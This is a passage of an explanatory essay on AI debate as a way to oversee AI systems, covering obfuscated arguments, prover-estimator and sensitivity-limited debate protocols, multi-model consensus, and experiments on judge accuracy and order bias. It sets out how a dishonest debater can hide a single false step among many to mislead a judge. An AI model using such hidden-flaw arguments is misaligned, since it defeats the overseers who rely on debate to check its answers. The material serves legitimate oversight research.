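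The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent, which legal theorists and philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose Alice argues that Eve can travel, and Bob must challenge one of the two conditions before a judge drawn at random. Alice wins two times in three whichever condition he picks, but she would lose two times in three if the judge answered the whole question instead. If Bob learns who the judge is before he chooses, he can challenge the visa when the judge is Dan and the passport when it is Gita, so Alice wins only when it is Carol. Training can therefore teach a model opposite answers depending on whether Bob knows who the judge is, even though the same three people do the judging.

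### Decisions that people must share

Critics of the pluralist view can reply that some decisions require a single answer. A city choosing between two transit designs, for example, can't build both. If the procedure returns both, someone else must choose between them. If it abstains, the city keeps its present system, which is one of the options and may be the worst. Telling each resident which design suits them best also leaves the city to decide which one to build.

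A pluralist can answthat the city needs one decision, not one ideal verdict. Residents could vote or bargain, and accept the result because they think the procedure was fair, even if they don't believe every ideal judge would have agreed. This seems right, but it moves the disagreement to the choice of procedure. Eve's nine ideal selves chose Bali under one voting rule and Alaska under another. The residents would need to settle on a rule before they knew which design it favoured, and those who lost could still ask why the city had used that rule.

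The reply is stronger when people can't undo a decision. The safety case applies only where stakes are low, meaning that $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Here $\rho$ is the most harm any one decision can do, and $k$ is the number of decisions the agent makes before the developer retrains it. If a single bad decision can cost £10,000 and the developer retrains the agent after every 100 decisions, the agent can lose up to £1 million before the developer corrects it. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails where a few errors can do great harm.

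Improving a judge by small steps similarly relies on having time to notice a bad step. The faster transit design may require demolishing a neighbourhood, which Carol and Dan couldn't restore if they changed their minds after another year of reflection.

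## Whether the verdict survives limited debaters and small differences between judges

A city deciding whether to demolish a neighbourhood for a transit line would want a verdict that doesn't depend on which AI systems argued the case or which of two careful judges heard it. The minimax argument doesn't guarantee such a verdict, because it assumes perfect debaters and one fixed judge. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake.

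### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one path through a tree of claims is evidence about the whole tree because Bob chooses the path while looking for a flaw. This reasoning fails when the tree has a flaw that Bob can't find.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion with many steps, only a few of which are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. The paper's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number q and none above q. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor RSA-2048.

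Alice can keep dividing the ranges. After 20 rounds there are about a million, and at most two contain a factor. If Bob chooses at random each time, his chance of ending at a range with a factor is about 1 in 500,000.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob could persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof, so that a failure to find a flaw in Alice's argument means little. But they also give a recipe that hides the flaw in an argument for any false claim $F$. Alice picks a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true, and claims both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false. She then supports each with two more claims, using new statements $B$ and $C$ that also have even chances:

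1. If $B$, then $A$.
2. If claim 1 is true, then $A$.
3. If $C$, then "if $A$, then $F$".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if $A$, then $F$".

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| $A$ is false and $B$ is true | 1 |
| $A$ is false and $B$ is false | 2 |
| $A$ is true and $C$ is true | 3 |
| $A$ is true and $C$ is false | 4 |

Each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. A third level gives eight claims and ten levels give 1,024, still with only one false claim.

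Suppose a judge checks one of those 1,024 claims at random and finds it true. A sound argument would always pass this check, and this one would pass it 1,023 times in 1,024, so passing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If Carol began with a 60% chance that it was sound, she now gives it 60.02%. If Dan began at 40%, he now gives it 40.02%. After the debate, Carol still answers yes and Dan still answers no, even though they agree about every claim that anyone has checked. If Bob had unlimited computing power, he would find the flaw and convince them both.

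### The human debates

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while testing debate on people. Debaters argued about physics questions, such as how an iceberg floats or how a ball on a string moves, in front of judges who knew little physics. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and missed at least one on an easy physics quiz, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

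Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the opponent can question an earlier saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Another trick was to keep returning to the same question forever, so the researchers made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic.

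Scoring also had to change. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever debater came closer to what happened, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. The researchers replaced this method with a scoring rule under which a debater does best on average by stating the correct probability.

None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments looked much the same, because they were also long and a mistake in any of many steps could undermine the conclusion. In one comparison, the debaters' largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom of the tree was roughly 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater on such claims, a judge often had to be at least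 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A judge who could reach only 98% might side with the dishonest debater.

This evidence is only suggestive. Barnes and Christiano report no win rates, and a commenter who asked whether other experts could find the hidden flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. But a dishonest debater needs only one such argument per question, and an AI system might be much better at constructing them than these human debaters were.

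Amplification has the same problem. $H$ may split a question into sub-questions that $X$ can't answer reliably. The resulting tree can return a wrong answer and still look just like a good one until someone examines every part of it. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate could verify any conclusion supported by steps a person can understand, however many there were. They now think the argument must either be short enough to check in training or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could overturn it. Later protocols take these two approaches.

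### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice writes out every step of her argument and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes, as with the circuit of logic gates. Since each step is simple enough for a person to judge, Bob can find a mistake by reading the list. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest side's work grows as $T\log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the judge answers consistently, the number of judgments does not depend on the argument's length.

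The drawback is that someone has to write the whole argument. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a harder case, where an AI system may have learned from its training data a quick way to answer some questions, but a version of its reasoning that people could check might be about as long as all that data.

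Debaters could save work by expanding only the disputed parts of an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. If Bob chooses one step and Alice explains only that one, they need 2,000 steps in total. But Alice can then include a false step that neither of them can recognize as false, and Bob may have to ask for all 1,000 explanations to find it.

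*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a way for Bob to catch Alice claiming knowledge she doesn't have. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. He knows the answer and she doesn't, so he can catch her if she claims to know. This requires Bob to invent questions that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, which he can't do for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions. Alice might also reply that she doesn't know, and nobody has worked out when that answer should count against her in the original debate.

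### Estimating the sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate (2025), Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. She gains if she correctly predicts how his earlier estimate will conflict with his later ones. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's later estimates. The rewards grow each round, so catching a conflict in a late round makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

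Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides another flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice gains very little by pointing out errors this small, so she no longer benefits from hiding a flaw.

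But Bob could give the same ten estimates if all ten sub-claims were true, and an honest Alice would then gain very little too. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. When a conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, $\rho$ is 10. If each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being false, it could be that exactly one is false every time, and the conclusion would then always fail.

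Chen, Li and Xun found that the original paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and joined as authors to correct it. The corrected theorem assumes that Alice can nearly always find a stable argument and answer all its sub-claims, where $\varepsilon$ measures how often she may fail. She then answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. If she can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true.

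This guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so any particular verdict may be wrong. The proof constructs Bob's winning strategy by repeatedly testing his estimates against Alice, using the true answers. Nobody could do this in practice, so the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and how large he needs to be. His size may grow in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims at each step. With 99 sub-claims, that factor is more than $10^{89}$, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

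Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes admired the technical work but commented that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that repeatedly split questions. Another objection in the discussion was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in *Debate update*. This seems right, because the honest physics arguments depended on many steps, any of which could undermine the conclusion. Those arguments aren't stable, so the protocol would reject them along with the dishonest ones.

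Irving replied that the protocol also requires Alice to know the answers to her own sub-claims. Without this condition, she could use algebra to restate almost any problem so that much independent evidence supports the answer, which would make stability easy to achieve but useless. He agreed that researchers need better experiments, and said that most studies of scalable oversight since the original debate paper had been too small or weak to detect obfuscated arguments. The lack of such arguments in those studies is therefore poor evidence that the problem has gone away.

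### Limiting an argument's sensitivity

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Everyone first agrees on a rule for combining sub-answers, a number of levels $d$ and a limit $\rho$ on how sensitive the argument may be. Alice then answers the main question, and each level works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she gave for the current claim, she loses.
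2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-answers. If the result is above $\rho$, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves down to it.

After $d$ levels, the judge answers the remaining claim directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her and loses otherwise.

The measure in the second step is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of at least zero, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and he makes the total as small as possible. That total is the sensitivity:

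$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

He then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. A matching calculation puts weights $w_B$ on the blocks instead, and makes their total as large as possible:

$$\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{B \text{ containing } i} w_B \le 1 \;\text{ for every sub-claim } i.$$

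Again, no weight may be negative. By a standard theorem about linear programs, the two totals are equal.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support her answer, and she says that 66 do. Someone would have to overturn 17 of those 66 to leave her with 49, which is not a majority. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of $1/17$, and the sensitivity is $66/17$, or about 3.9. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, overturning one would be enough, so each would need a weight of 1 and the sensitivity would be 50.

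| Papers Alice claims, out of 99 | Rule | Mistakes needed to change the conclusion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Majority | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | Majority | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | Majority | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | Majority | 1 | 50 |
| 99 | All papers must agree | 1 | 99 |

Bob doesn't need to know where Alice's mistakes are. If her answer to the current claim is false, correcting all her mistaken sub-answers would change the conclusion, so those sub-answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most $\rho$. Bob therefore has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a sub-claim that she answered wrongly. The same applies at each level below, so the chance that Alice's false answer leads to a claim on which the judge contradicts her is at least

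$$\rho^{-d}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. A single debate is therefore weak evidence, but the developer can repeat it. The chance that a false answer survives 300 independent debates is at most $(63/64)^{300}$, or about 0.9%. The judge gives 300 answers in these debates, while a full tree with 99 sub-claims at every step has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If $\rho$ were 50, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate would be only 1 in 125,000, and the developer would need more than 570,000 debates for the same confidence.

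An honest Alice wins every debate if she has an argument within the limit and knows the answers to its sub-claims, so repetition doesn't hurt her. With enough repetitions, Bob also beats a lie with high probability. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. Their guarantee applies to each question, while the one for prover-estimator debate applies to an average. If two developers train different debaters who both play honestly, they'll get the same verdict from the same judge, except in the rare cases where a lie would also have survived.

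Sometimes, though, there is no verdict. If neither yes nor no has an argument within the limit, Alice must still pick one, and Bob can defeat her either way, so her loss doesn't show which answer is correct. Prover-estimator debate is also still open to the objection that it rejects honest arguments that need every one of their steps, along with obfuscated arguments that depend on a single hidden flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests checking mathematical proofs with software and using debate for conclusions that rest on a large amount of uncertain evidence.

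Neither paper tests its protocol on real debaters. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This training resembles debate, but it doesn't test whether debaters can find low-sensitivity arguments for questions that depend on human judgment.

### Why a cleverer protocol wouldn't help much

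Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box. They imagine a checker who sees the whole tree of claims, has an honest Bob to help, and may put $m$ questions to the judge. Suppose every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and all the claims at the bottom are different. Then there are always two possible judges for whom the main claim has opposite answers, but whom the checker can hardly tell apart. The checker's chance of accepting the claim differs between them by at most

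$$m\rho^{-d}.$$

In the proof, the two judges differ only on a sensitive block that the checker rarely asks about. Unless the checker asks about that block, both judges give the same replies. To be right 99% of the time with either judge, the checker must therefore ask at least $0.98\rho^d$ questions. At $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this is 63 questions, so the protocol's 300 is less than five times the minimum.

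The same proof also shows why agreement between judges can be misleading evidence. If every step has a sensitivity of 50 and there are three levels, 300 questions change the chance of acceptance by at most 0.24 percentage points. A developer who ran a check of that size with each judge would probably get the same result twice, even if a full examination of the tree would lead the judges to opposite verdicts.

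A protocol could beat this bound if it had access to the judge's reasoning, the way one can read a program's code. Li and colleagues think the known methods for using such access are unlikely to work for human judgment.

### Two judges who nearly agree

None of these papers covers how much two real judges could differ before reaching different verdicts, but the answer follows from the mathematics. Suppose Carol and Dan accept the same tree of claims and the same rules for combining answers, and differ only about some of the claims at the bottom. If a conclusion needs every sub-claim to be true, one such difference can reverse the verdict, however large the tree is. Under the majority rule, with 66 of 99 sub-claims true at each relevant step, reversing the verdict takes at least 17 differences. With two levels, Dan must reject 17 of the main sub-claims that Carol accepts, and he must reject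 17 of the claims below each of those to do so.

| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Fewest differences that reverse the verdict | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 17 | 17% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 289 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 4,913 | 0.5% |

Low sensitivity therefore protects the verdict against small differences between judges, but the protection weakens as the tree gets deeper.

The argument about catching lies generalizes this. Suppose Alice always gives Carol's answers, but Dan is the judge. If Dan's verdict on the tree is the opposite of Carol's, Alice's main answer is false by his standards, so she must lose with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. Her answers fit the rules and stay within the limit, so she can lose only when the debate ends at a claim on which Carol and Dan differ. So if Bob's method selects such a claim with probability below $\rho^{-d}$, Carol and Dan must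 have the same verdict.

A developer could check this in advance by showing both judges a sample of claims that Bob's method selects. At $\rho = 4$ and three levels, disagreement on fewer than one claim in 64 guarantees the same verdict. At ten levels, the threshold is about one in a million, and no realistic sample of human judgments could show that two people disagree so rarely. Above the threshold, the guarantee no longer applies, though the verdicts may still match.

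The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the disputed claims are the ones that matter most. If Dan disagreed with Carol about a random 10% of the 99 papers, the majority would change less than one time in 10,000. But people usually disagree for a reason. If 17 of the 66 supporting papers rely on surveys, and Dan doesn't trust surveys, that one difference of opinion reverses his verdict. Counting disputed claims can therefore make the judges' errors seem more independent of each other, and the verdict safer, than they are.

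Even when two judges reach the same verdict, a debater trained with one may fail with the other. Suppose Carol and Dan differ on 1% of the claims that Bob's method selects. This is below one in 64, so they agree about the main claim. But if Alice gives Carol's answers in 300 debates judged by Dan, she has about a 95% chance of losing at least one. A developer who rejects her answer after a single loss would be rejecting an answer that Dan would accept after examining the whole tree. Alice could learn Dan's answers, or the developer could allow a few losses. Allowing losses would take thousands of debates, because a false answer might lose only 1.6% of them, and fewer debates can't reliably distinguish that rate from 1%.

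So far Carol and Dan have given fixed answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judges who answer yes or no with some probability, which can represent a panel or one uncertain person. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she thinks 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, the developer asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Disagreement within the panel is not a problem, because Alice only has to predict what share of people will see a flaw.

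A different panel may still lead to a different verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound this effect with a number $K$. If two judges' chances of saying yes differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every question, their chances of a final yes differ by less than $K\varepsilon$. A yes verdict requires a chance above two thirds and a no verdict requires one below one third, so the judges can reach opposite verdicts only if $\varepsilon$ is more than $1/(3K)$. For $K = 2$, they would have to differ by more than about 17 percentage points on some question. A smaller difference could still leave the second judge with no verdict.

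$K$ can be roughly as large as the number of steps, and then tiny differences between judges matter. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if the judge approves all 1,000 of its clauses. Carol is certain to approve each clause, so she always accepts the contract. Dan approves each clause with a chance of 99.8%, so he accepts the contract with a chance of $0.998^{1000}$, or about 14%, and his verdict is no. The number of judgments the debate requires also grows with $K^2$. Even at $K = 1$, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, so it is a proof of what is possible and not a practical design.

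Judges can also differ about the rule for combining answers, which Li and colleagues assume everyone settles at the start. Suppose Carol requires a simple majority of the 99 papers, while Dan requires at least two thirds. If 66 papers support the claim, both judges accept it, but the sensitivity is 3.9 under Carol's rule and 66 under Dan's. With a limit of 4, Alice could therefore defend the claim to Carol but not to Dan. If only 65 papers support the claim, Carol accepts it and Dan rejects it, even though they agree about every paper.

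## Whether the verdict depends on order, wording and length

Carol and Dan may also reach different verdicts because they heard different debates. The debates may have differed in length, in which side spoke first or in how the question was worded. The minimax argument shows that there is one verdict for each set of rules, but order, wording and length are part of the rules, so the argument doesn't show whether changing them would change the verdict.

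### Debates that never settle

A longer debate doesn't always bring the judge closer to a final answer. Suppose every argument has a rebuttal, and the judge accepts an argument unless an accepted argument rebuts it. Alice says that Eve's passport will arrive in time, because a clerk said so. Bob replies that the clerk was looking at someone else's application. Alice replies that the clerk read out Eve's reference number, Bob replies that Eve has since received a new number, and so on.

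The last statement always stands, because nobody has answered it. The one before it falls, the one before that stands, and so on back to Alice's opening claim, which stands if the number of statements is odd and falls if it is even. A developer who allows 99 statements therefore gets the opposite verdict from one who allows 100. Each length gives a single verdict, but adding one more statement always reverses it.

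As with HCH and its chains of questions, the verdict settles once the debate is longer than the longest line of argument, but that line may have far more statements than anyone can read.

The verdict can also settle if each rebuttal matters less than the one before. Suppose the judge's log-odds start at 0 and the statements change them by +2, −1, +0.5, −0.25 and so on. The running totals are 2, 1, 1.5 and 1.25, and they approach 4/3, a probability of about 79%. The total is always positive, so the verdict is yes at every length. The judge can stop at 1.25 if it knows that the next change will be at most 0.125 and that later changes will keep halving, because together they can't bring the total down to zero. But shrinking rebuttals don't guarantee a settled verdict if the total approaches zero. With running totals of 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, the judge's probability approaches 50% while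 the yes-or-no verdict changes after every statement.

### A formal model of deliberation

Another way to stop a discussion from going in circles is to restrict how people may reuse an argument. Chung and Duggan (2019) studied the effects of such restrictions in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*. They were responding to political theorists who hope that reasoned discussion can justify a collective decision when voting can't, since majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

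Their model has a set of positions and a set $A$ of arguments. For any two positions $x$ and $y$, the set $p(x,y)$ contains the arguments that favour $x$ over $y$. Each argument favours exactly one of any two positions, and an argument that favours $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ also favours $x$ over $z$, so each argument ranks all the positions without ties. In their example, a couple is choosing a car.

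| Rank | Fuel economy | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Second | Minivan | Sports car | Sedan |
| Third | Sports car | Sedan | Minivan |

At any time, one car is the current choice. In each round, someone proposes a car and argues for it. Chung and Duggan compare three sets of rules.

In a myopic discussion, the proposed car replaces the current one whenever the latest argument favours it, whatever people said earlier. Arguments about fuel economy can move the couple from the sports car to the minivan and then to the sedan. Arguments about cost can then move them to the sports car and on to the minivan, and arguments about performance can move them to the sedan and back to the sports car, where they started. A myopic discussion can settle only on a position that no argument counts against, and here there isn't one. It can also keep returning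 to a position that is worse than some other on every argument.

In a constructive discussion, people can reuse an argument only for a position it ranks higher than any it has already supported. With finitely many positions, such a discussion always settles on a position that some argument ranks first, but which one depends on the order of the arguments. If the couple considers the cheapest car, then the fastest, then the most economical, they end with the sedan, because each argument has already supported the car it ranks first and can't be used again. If they leave cost until last, they end with the minivan, and if they leave performance until last, they end with the sports car.

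A debate follows the same rule, but two people with opposite preferences take turns to choose the proposals. Suppose the wife likes the sports car best and the minivan least, and the husband the reverse. Write $x^a$ for the position that argument $a$ ranks first. Chung and Duggan prove that every equilibrium ends at the same compromise $x^*$, whichever car the couple starts from. The compromise comes first on some argument and satisfies

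$$\#\{a : x^a \text{ is better than } x^* \text{ for player } i\} \le \frac{|A|}{2}\quad\text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

It is the middle one when the arguments' top choices are lined up in order of one player's preference. Here it is the sedan.

The couple reaches the sedan indirectly. If the wife opened with the sports car on performance, she would use up her best argument, and her husband could answer with the sedan on fuel economy. Only cost would then remain, and the couple would end up with the minivan. So she proposes the minivan herself, on cost, while she can still replace it. Her husband can't make the minivan the final choice, so he uses up performance by proposing the sports car. Only fuel economy remains, and the wife proposes the sedan.

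### How far the compromise is independent of the route

Chung and Duggan call this outcome path-independent, meaning that it doesn't depend on the starting position, but it can still depend on the debate's length. In their model the debate continues until nobody can change the result. If the couple instead agrees to stop after a fixed number of rounds, with the wife going first, working back from the last round gives these results.

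| Rounds allowed | Last speaker | Result of best play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wife | Sports car |
| 2 | Husband | Minivan |
| 3 | Wife | Sports car |
| 4 or more | Either | Sedan |

In a short debate, the last speaker wins by saving their best argument for the end. To prevent this, the other player needs two turns, one to use up the argument and one to replace the car it supports. Both players get two turns only if the debate has at least four rounds. The winner therefore alternates as rounds are added, as it did with the passport, until the debate reaches four rounds, and from then on the result stays the same.

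The outcome also depends on how people divide up their reasons, even when nothing about the cars changes. Suppose the couple split cost into purchase price and insurance, and the minivan comes first on both. There are now four arguments, and both the minivan and the sedan satisfy the condition for a compromise. In the model, the first speaker then gets whichever of the two they prefer, so the wife gets the sedan if she starts and the husband gets the minivan if he does. If they also count repairs separately, and the minivan comes first there too, it wins whoever starts.

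This "debate" has no judge, unlike a debate between two AI systems. The players already agree which arguments favour which car, and a fixed rule applies them, so Carol and Dan could not weigh an argument differently. The players also care which car they get, whereas an AI debater trained to win will defend whatever answer wins. The verdict therefore depends partly on who is arguing. If the wife instead liked the sedan best and the sports car least, and the husband the reverse, the compromise would be the minivan. Such a compromise may be fair for a shared purchase, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a passport will arrive.

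### Models that talk until they agree

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure that has no judge or opposing sides. Several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, NeurIPS 2024) analyses when this procedure leads to the majority's opinion.

They treat a model as inferring a hidden idea $\theta$, which they call a latent concept, from the text in front of it. Let $x$ be the question, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the answers from the last round and $z'$ a possible new answer. With all probabilities taken from the model itself,

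$$P(z' \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \;\propto\; \sum_\theta P(z'\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

This assumes that the question and the other answers affect the new answer only through the idea the model infers from them. The product at the end represents the influence of the other models, and it counts every answer as separate evidence, even when several come from copies of the same model.

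Suppose the question alone makes the right idea eight times as likely as a wrong one, but each of the other models gives an answer that fits the wrong idea twice as well as the right one. Three such answers make the two ideas equally likely. Five make the wrong idea four times as likely as the right one, and ten make it 128 times as likely. If the ten answers came from copies with the same training, they may provide little more evidence than one answer would.

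Estornell and Liu prove that, with identical models, the chance that another round of debate changes the most likely idea approaches zero as the number of models grows. When enough answers express one idea, that idea alone determines a model's next answer, regardless of the other answers and the question. They also define a misconception as a wrong idea that a model rates as a better fit than the true one for more than half of the relevant questions. The more models share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy of the final answers.

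The first two results concern very large groups, but a small experiment had a similar result. Estornell and Liu prompted models to produce 11 answers, a chosen number of which gave a target answer. The more often the target appeared, the more likely a model was to repeat it in the next round. Following the majority still often improved accuracy. Six copies of GPT-3.5 rose from 53% to 88% on arithmetic but only from 73% to 74% on high-school exam questions, and six copies of Mistral fell from 66% to 65% on the exam questions. Dropping repetitive or irrelevant answers between rounds and correcting errors in the rest raised the GPT-3.5 group to 79% on the exam questions.

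The copies can agree at the end of every run and still reach different verdicts in different runs. Suppose each copy independently starts with "yes" 60% of the time, and all of them then adopt the initial majority's answer. Five copies will end with "yes" in 68% of runs, so two runs will disagree about 43% of the time. With 101 copies, two runs will disagree only about 4% of the time. The verdict is then stable only because the larger group's majority nearly always matches the slight leaning that every copy shares.

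A judged debate gives both answers an advocate, no matter how many copies favour one of them, which removes the majority's advantage. Debate doesn't help if the judge shares the majority's misconception and the honest debater can't correct it.

### The main experiments with judges

The best-known experiments on judged debate date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now old. In most of them, the debaters have read a short story that the judge hasn't. The judge must choose between two answers to a question about the story, and the debaters can show the judge short quotations that software checks against the text. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

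Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. They collected 413 debates and consultancies, some with GPT-4 as the debater or adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and selected the most persuasive arguments, sometimes from 16 or more attempts. Both people and models judged these debates.

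| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | With one adviser | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a wider range of material, with 128 questions from each of nine sets covering mathematics, logic, science and images as well as reading. The main debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every set. It also beat a judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but it had little or no advantage over the lone judge when everyone had the same information.

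Debate is meant to train the debaters on the judge's decisions, which these experiments didn't do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained them this way. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says this project, led by Samuel Arnesen, fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. It also trained a better-calibrated judge, because the AI judge in the earlier work had accepted a single adviser's answer about 90% of the time. As the debaters grew stronger, the judge's accuracy rose significantly with debate but not with the other methods tested.

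### What the experiments found about length and order

In the study by Michael and colleagues, human judges decided after each round whether to continue the debate, and they sometimes stopped too soon. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For a judge who gave the right answer 80%, another round therefore raised their score only if it increased that probability to about 83%. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning.

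Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate. Longer arguments were also more persuasive to GPT-4-Turbo, so the researchers imposed strict word limits. Kenton and colleagues found that the number of turns had little effect on accuracy.

None of this tests whether the winner changes depending on which side speaks last. The debaters in the study by Khan and colleagues wrote each round's arguments simultaneously, so neither could answer the other's final statement. Adding a round gave each side one more turn.

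The order in which a judge read the two sides affected some verdicts. Khan and colleagues showed model judges each debate twice, with the debaters' positions swapped, and found that some judges' accuracy changed greatly. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias, while human judges of debates had little. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision after the swap and was more than 98% confident both times. Khan and colleagues used both orders to measure accuracy more fairly, but the two judgments cancel out on any question where the swap reverses the decision.

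Kenton and colleagues report that using both orders had little effect on accuracy. Yet Kenton told Quanta Magazine (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*) that language models are susceptible to inconsequential features, such as who had the last word. Both can be true, because accuracy is an average. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions in each order, so that accuracy is 80% both times. Swapping the order changes no verdicts if the judge gets the same 20 questions wrong again, but it changes 40 if the judge gets 20 entirely different questions wrong.

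The same judge can also reach different verdicts on the same debate. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority decision, accuracy rose by four percentage points, which could happen only if some of the repeated judgments disagreed. Changing the judge changed the win rates for the same debates and the ranking of the 20 debaters. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the two best human judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, while average accuracy was 84%. Differences remain among newer models, since the 2026 comparison of AI judges found that debate helped GPT-5.2 and may have harmed Claude Sonnet 4.

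### Why accuracy doesn't measure uniqueness

These experiments measure how often a judge picks the answer marked as correct. High accuracy implies some agreement, as it did for the two agents in the safety case, but only on questions with one correct answer. The cases that matter most for uniqueness have no answer key. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, told Quanta Magazine that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, whereas many real questions are grey and need nuance.

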